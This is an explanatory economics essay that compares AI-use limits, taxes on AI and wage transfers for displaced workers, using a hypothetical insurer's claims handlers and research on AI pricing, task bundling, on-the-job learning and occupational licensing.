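If the insurer has no competitors, who pays depends on how the law sets the minimum number of workers. A flat minimum of 40 people costs the same however many policies the insurer sells, so it doesn't change the most profitable price, and the owners pay all of it. If the minimum rises with the number of claims, each policy becomes more expensive to serve. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist raises its price by half the extra cost per policy. It then sells fewer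 policies, so its owners still lose about $1.554 million, and customers lose roughly another $777,000.

A law limiting AI use is worse for the workers it protects if it covers only some competitors. An insurer that sends its claims to an office abroad avoids the cost of complying, so a domestic insurer can't raise its premiums to cover that cost without losing customers. The domestic insurer's owners pay at first, but if the business then shrinks or closes, the 40 handlers lose their jobs anyway and the competitor gains customers.

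Small firms would suffer most from a flat minimum. An insurer with a tenth of a large insurer's business has enough work for ten handlers. If it had to employ forty, their salaries would cost $120 per claim, while its AI system could handle a claim for $9. Large insurers might support the law because it would hurt their smaller rivals more. Requiring four handlers for every ten handlers' worth of work would treat both insurers alike. Exempting small firms would also help them, but it would give them a reason to stay small.

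The same $1.554 million could pay for wage insurance. If all 97 dismissed handlers found jobs at $44,400, the money would cover the whole difference from their old pay, with about $41,000 left over. If the insurance covered half the difference, as the old US programme did, the money would be enough for 199 people. By comparison, the law gives 37 of the 97 handlers their old pay and the other 60 nothing extra.

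### What dearer AI does for workers

A government could also limit AI by making it more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what price would be best for society. For each of 525 US occupations, they imagine a single supplier whose AI can do the work at half the cost of a person. A supplier that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule,

(*P* − *C*)/*P* = 1/*ε*,

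where *P* is the price, *C* is the cost of supplying one more unit and *ε* measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number that falls if the supplier cares about giving people access to AI and rises if it cares about protecting wages.

In one set of calculations, a profit-seeking AI supplier first charges 32 percent more than its costs. The markup rises to 50 percent as workers leave the occupation and stop competing with the AI. A planner who cared equally about people's welfare and stable wages would start with a markup of 7 percent for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent for AI that replaces the best-paid, then lower both to zero over time.

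If the insurer's supplier charges a 32 percent markup, its $18,000 system costs about $13,600 to provide. The planner would want a price of at most $14,600, so a tax that raised the price above $18,000 would move it further from that level. The supplier's market power already protects workers at consumers' expense. When the price is far above cost, raising it further deprives buyers of AI that is worth much more to them than it costs to supply, and adds only modest protection for workers.

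Protecting low-paid jobs also helps poor households less than one might expect. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

The conclusion reverses if AI suppliers compete. If rivals had driven the price down to $13,600, a small tax would do buyers little harm, and protecting wages would become the main reason to depart from the market price. The planner's 7 percent would then justify a tax of up to about $950 per load. The case for protection is also stronger in the first few years, when AI replaces low-paid workers, and in countries where taxes and benefits do less to cushion losses.

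In the model, workers leave exposed occupations at a rate of 4 percent a year and their wages fall, but nobody becomes unemployed. It therefore leaves out the handler who would benefit most from a limit, the one who finds no other work. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, are more pessimistic about higher AI prices. In their main model, a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist, and the firms that adopt it stop using unskilled workers altogether. Those workers move into the rest of the economy and push down wages there, so people in jobs that AI never touched also earn less. If the supplier then raises its fees a little, firms raise their prices rather than rehire workers, more money leaves the country, and real wages usually fall for both skilled and unskilled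 workers. Unskilled workers' real wages may not fall if the rest of the economy needs both kinds of worker in nearly fixed proportions.

Unlike a foreign supplier's fee, a domestic tax goes to the government. In this model, the supplier often charges the most that firms will pay, so a tax might force it to lower its fee. Its foreign owners would then pay part of the tax. This would raise money but not bring back jobs.

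### Senior jobs saved and junior jobs lost

A law can protect one worker at the expense of another in the same office. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how employers group tasks into jobs. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so having an expert do simple work is expensive. But when two people share the work, the second has to reconstruct what the first did. Employers set the boundary between jobs where these two costs balance.

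Suppose a junior handler at an insurer assembles each claim file and a senior handler decides the claim. AI then becomes able to assemble the files. Without a law, the insurer might keep the junior handler to run the software and deal with odd cases. If a law makes the senior handler responsible for the whole claim, the insurer has her run the software and dismisses the junior handler. Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks in this way can preserve the top job and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

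California's new rule on lawyers could protect their jobs by stopping them from fully handing over core legal work to AI, but it doesn't protect the people who assist them. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks in a job. A law that makes tasks harder to separate benefits whoever holds the combined job.

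People who hold protected jobs and people who want them can have opposite interests in the same tool. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects of automation depend on which tasks it removes. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and wages may rise as employment falls. More people can do the job if software takes over its most demanding task instead, and employment may then rise as wages fall. Banning software that does the demanding task would protect current clerks' pay by keeping other people out of the job.

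Dismissal protection may also make it harder for new workers to find jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the fall seems to have been larger in countries with stricter dismissal law. This difference is only suggestive, but we would expect it if employers avoid hiring people they can't easily dismiss.

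### Lost learning

People who don't get a first job lose experience as well as pay. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which people start as workers, learn from the tasks they do, and later become managers who create new tasks. How fast they learn depends on the tasks that firms leave to them:

learning rate = *δ*(*f* − *τ*),

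where *f* is the number of tasks in the occupation, *τ* is the number that firms automate and *δ* is how much people learn from each.

Cheaper AI affects both the number of tasks in an occupation and the number that firms automate. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks and firms have automated 40, so beginners can learn from the other 60. If the occupation has many skilled managers, cheaper AI might help them expand it to 150 tasks while firms automate 70, which leaves beginners 80 to learn from. If it has few skilled managers, the total might rise only to 105 while firms automate 95. Beginners would then have only ten tasks to learn from, so the next generation of managers will be even less skilled.

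When people can learn a great deal on the job, the model of Afrouzi and colleagues allows both a high-learning and a low-learning economy at the same price of AI. They call the worst low-learning outcome, in which firms automate all entry-level work, a human-capital trap. Workers are much worse off in the low-learning economy, but firms earn almost the same profits in both, so they have little reason to avoid it. Employers also can't keep the benefit of training beginners to themselves, because beginners can take their skills elsewhere. Starting pay would be a poor warning sign because it is higher in the low-learning economy, where people become managers early and few workers are left. People in that economy still earn less over their lives.

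Afrouzi and colleagues warn that taxing all AI could backfire, because managers also use it to create the tasks that beginners learn from. They would tax the profits from automation and subsidise spending on new tasks at the same rate. This is hard in practice, since a firm may use one subscription both to automate work and to create new tasks.

Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment that gives the theory some support. People randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer of the skills they would need for their careers. But the two economies exist only in the model, and the numerical example uses assumed values. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) adds a possible benefit, which is that experts who supervise fewer beginners may teach each one better.

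Requiring the insurer to keep at least 40 handlers who do real work would preserve some of this training. If a tenth of them left each year, the insurer would have four openings a year, compared with about one every three years if it had a staff of three. But recruits who only signed off on claims would learn very little about them, and the insurer could fill all four openings with experienced people from other firms. A law meant to preserve training would therefore have to require training posts as well as a minimum headcount.

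### What licensing has done

Occupational licensing is the closest well-studied case of a law that reserves work for certain people. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. Electricians, for example, need a licence in Arizona but not in New Mexico. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and reduced employment by 29 percent. In an occupation of 100 people each earning $60,000, that would leave 71 people each earning $69,000.

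Licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers by about 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of that loss, because their higher pay covered only 60 percent of what the required training cost them. Customers paid higher prices, but they valued the service more, which offset 80 percent of the increase.

Incumbents can still do well because new licensing laws often let people who already do the work continue without further training. They receive the higher pay, while later entrants bear the cost. Kleiner and Soltas consider this consistent with the fact that incumbents often support licensing.

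The study measures occupations that some states license and others don't. For those that every state licenses, such as medicine, its estimates suggest that licensing makes customers value the work 50 percent more, enough to justify the cost. Limits on AI might likewise be worth more where customers can't easily judge quality and mistakes are serious.

A minimum staffing rule raises employment in an occupation, whereas a licensing requirement reduces it by keeping people out. The evidence on licensing so applies better to laws like the one in Illinois, which bars both AI and unlicensed people from providing therapy.

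Workers in other occupations may lose earnings too. The economist Samuel Dodini studied this effect of occupational licensing by comparing areas on either side of state borders (NHH, *The Spillover Effects of Labor Regulations on the Structure of Earnings*, 2023). A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of licensed workers was associated with 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower earnings in occupations that use similar skills, according to the Cato Institute's *occupational licensing*. The losses were larger for women, Black workers and foreign-born Hispanic workers.

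In a Cato Institute summary of the research, Dodini estimates that for each dollar workers gain from the licensing of their own occupation, they lose about $2.23 from the licensing of others. Dodini found no evidence that these losses come from excluded workers crowding into unlicensed jobs, and in fact employment in an occupation fell when similar occupations became more licensed. Workers may instead have less power to ask for a raise because they have fewer other jobs to go to. If limits on AI spread across occupations, each could look good to the people it covers and still leave most workers worse off. However, this depends on the limits closing jobs to outsiders, as licences do.

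### Who can win protection

The costs of a limit are easy to overlook because few policyholders will campaign over 78 cents a year. A handler has more reason to campaign, since each stands to gain at least $15,600. But the handlers have to organise first, while the insurer's owners, who may lose $1.554 million, already have lawyers and lobbyists.

The workers who have won the strongest terms could often stop something valuable by striking. Dockworkers can close a port, and screenwriters can halt a season of television. Teachers and nurses have large unions and public sympathy. Claims handlers have much less leverage, because an insurer whose AI system already works can outlast a strike. Like most people in jobs exposed to AI, they are also unlikely to have a union. California's new laws reserve teaching for people but give no similar protection to claims handlers, whose industry has been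 cutting jobs.

Licensing is another source of strength for workers. In 2022, 21.7 percent of employed Americans had a licence, about twice the share who belonged to a union (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, compares workers in 22 licensed occupations with similar workers in unlicensed ones from 1983 to 2019. The licensed workers' earnings advantage grew significantly in high-paying occupations but not in lower-paying ones. Licensed women and licensed workers without a degree lost some of their earlier advantage. Growing demand for skilled work, especially in health care, may explain part of this pattern, because strict entry requirements matter more when demand rises.

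Protection won this way is likely to miss many of the people who need it most. Lehr and Restrepo find that occupations at high risk from AI are spread across the income scale, so pay is a poor guide to who needs protection. Doctors and lawyers have licensing boards and professional associations to defend their work. A customer service worker on a short contract has neither, and someone who has never had an office job has no colleagues to organise with. Politicians could correct this by protecting occupations according to their risk from AI, but they would have to resist the groups that lobby hardest.

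### Losses when nobody sets a limit

Without a limit, the losses are just as unequal. Suppose the insurer's 97 handlers all live in one town. If 64 of them find jobs at $44,400 and 33 find nothing, they earn $2.98 million a year less than before, and the town's shops lose customers too. If competition is strong, the insurer's two million policyholders across the country each save about $2 a year. Even if the total saving is larger than the town's loss, little of it goes to people in the town.

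If competition is weak, policyholders may get none of the $4.02 million a year that automation saves. The insurer's owners could keep it all, or an AI supplier without rivals could take most of it. If the supplier raised its price from $18,000 to $55,000 per load, the insurer would still save $320,000 by automating, but the other $3.7 million would go to the supplier. That supplier may be in another country, the case that most worries Athey and Scott Morton.

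The costs of a limit have to be weighed against the losses that occur without one. A rule that costs policyholders 78 cents each to protect a town may seem fair, even to some of those who pay. The objection is that the same money would protect more of the town if spent in other ways.

### Three policies compared

Suppose the government imposes a tax of $15,540 on each of the insurer's 100 AI loads. It raises $1.554 million a year, exactly what a minimum of 40 working handlers costs. The AI system is still cheaper than a person, so the insurer automates as before, and the government shares the money among the 97 people who lose their jobs. If they all find other work at $44,400, the results are as follows:

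| Group | No action | Minimum of 40 handlers | Tax with transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 37 handlers the minimum would keep | $44,400 | $60,000 | About $60,400 |
| The other 60 dismissed handlers | $44,400 | $44,400 | About $60,400 |
| Openings for new handlers | One every three years | Four a year | One every three years |
| Saving per policy, if competition is strong | $2.01 | $1.23 | $1.23 |
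| Owners' saving, if competition is weak | $4.02 million | $2.47 million | $2.47 million |

The last two rows are alternatives, and the final one assumes that owners can't raise prices. Handlers as a group would gain much more from the tax than from the minimum, and they would still do slightly better under the tax if 60 cents of every dollar never reached them. The tax does nothing for entrants, though, unless the government spends some of the money on training.

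The result changes if there are no other jobs. Under the minimum, 37 people then earn $60,000 each, or $2.22 million in all, while the tax gives each of the 97 about $16,000. Workers receive more in total under the minimum because the handlers replace AI that the insurer would otherwise have to buy. But the other 60 receive nothing and might reasonably prefer the tax. A government could also raise the tax, up to the point where the insurer would rather employ people.

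A handler may also trust a wage from her employer more than a promise from the government, because few displaced workers received the help Congress promised them when it lowered trade barriers. The table leaves out this distrust, since it assumes that officials pay everyone on time.

The evidence behind these comparisons is uneven. Researchers have measured the effects of licensing on pay and employment, of a ban on self-service on petrol prices, and of wage insurance on older workers who lose their jobs. Limits on AI in offices are too new for comparable results. The claims that making AI more expensive does little for workers, that protecting senior jobs can eliminate junior ones, and that automation can trap an economy with too few skilled people rest mainly on models. The ranking of the three policies also rests mainly on a model, in this case of a hypothetical insurer, and could change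 with the number of other jobs available.

The transfers end as the 97 handlers retire, and the government can then repeal the tax or use it to pay for training posts. The minimum, by contrast, costs $1.554 million a year for as long as the AI system's price stays at $18,000 per load. If that price fell to $6,000, keeping the same 37 jobs would cost about $2.0 million a year.
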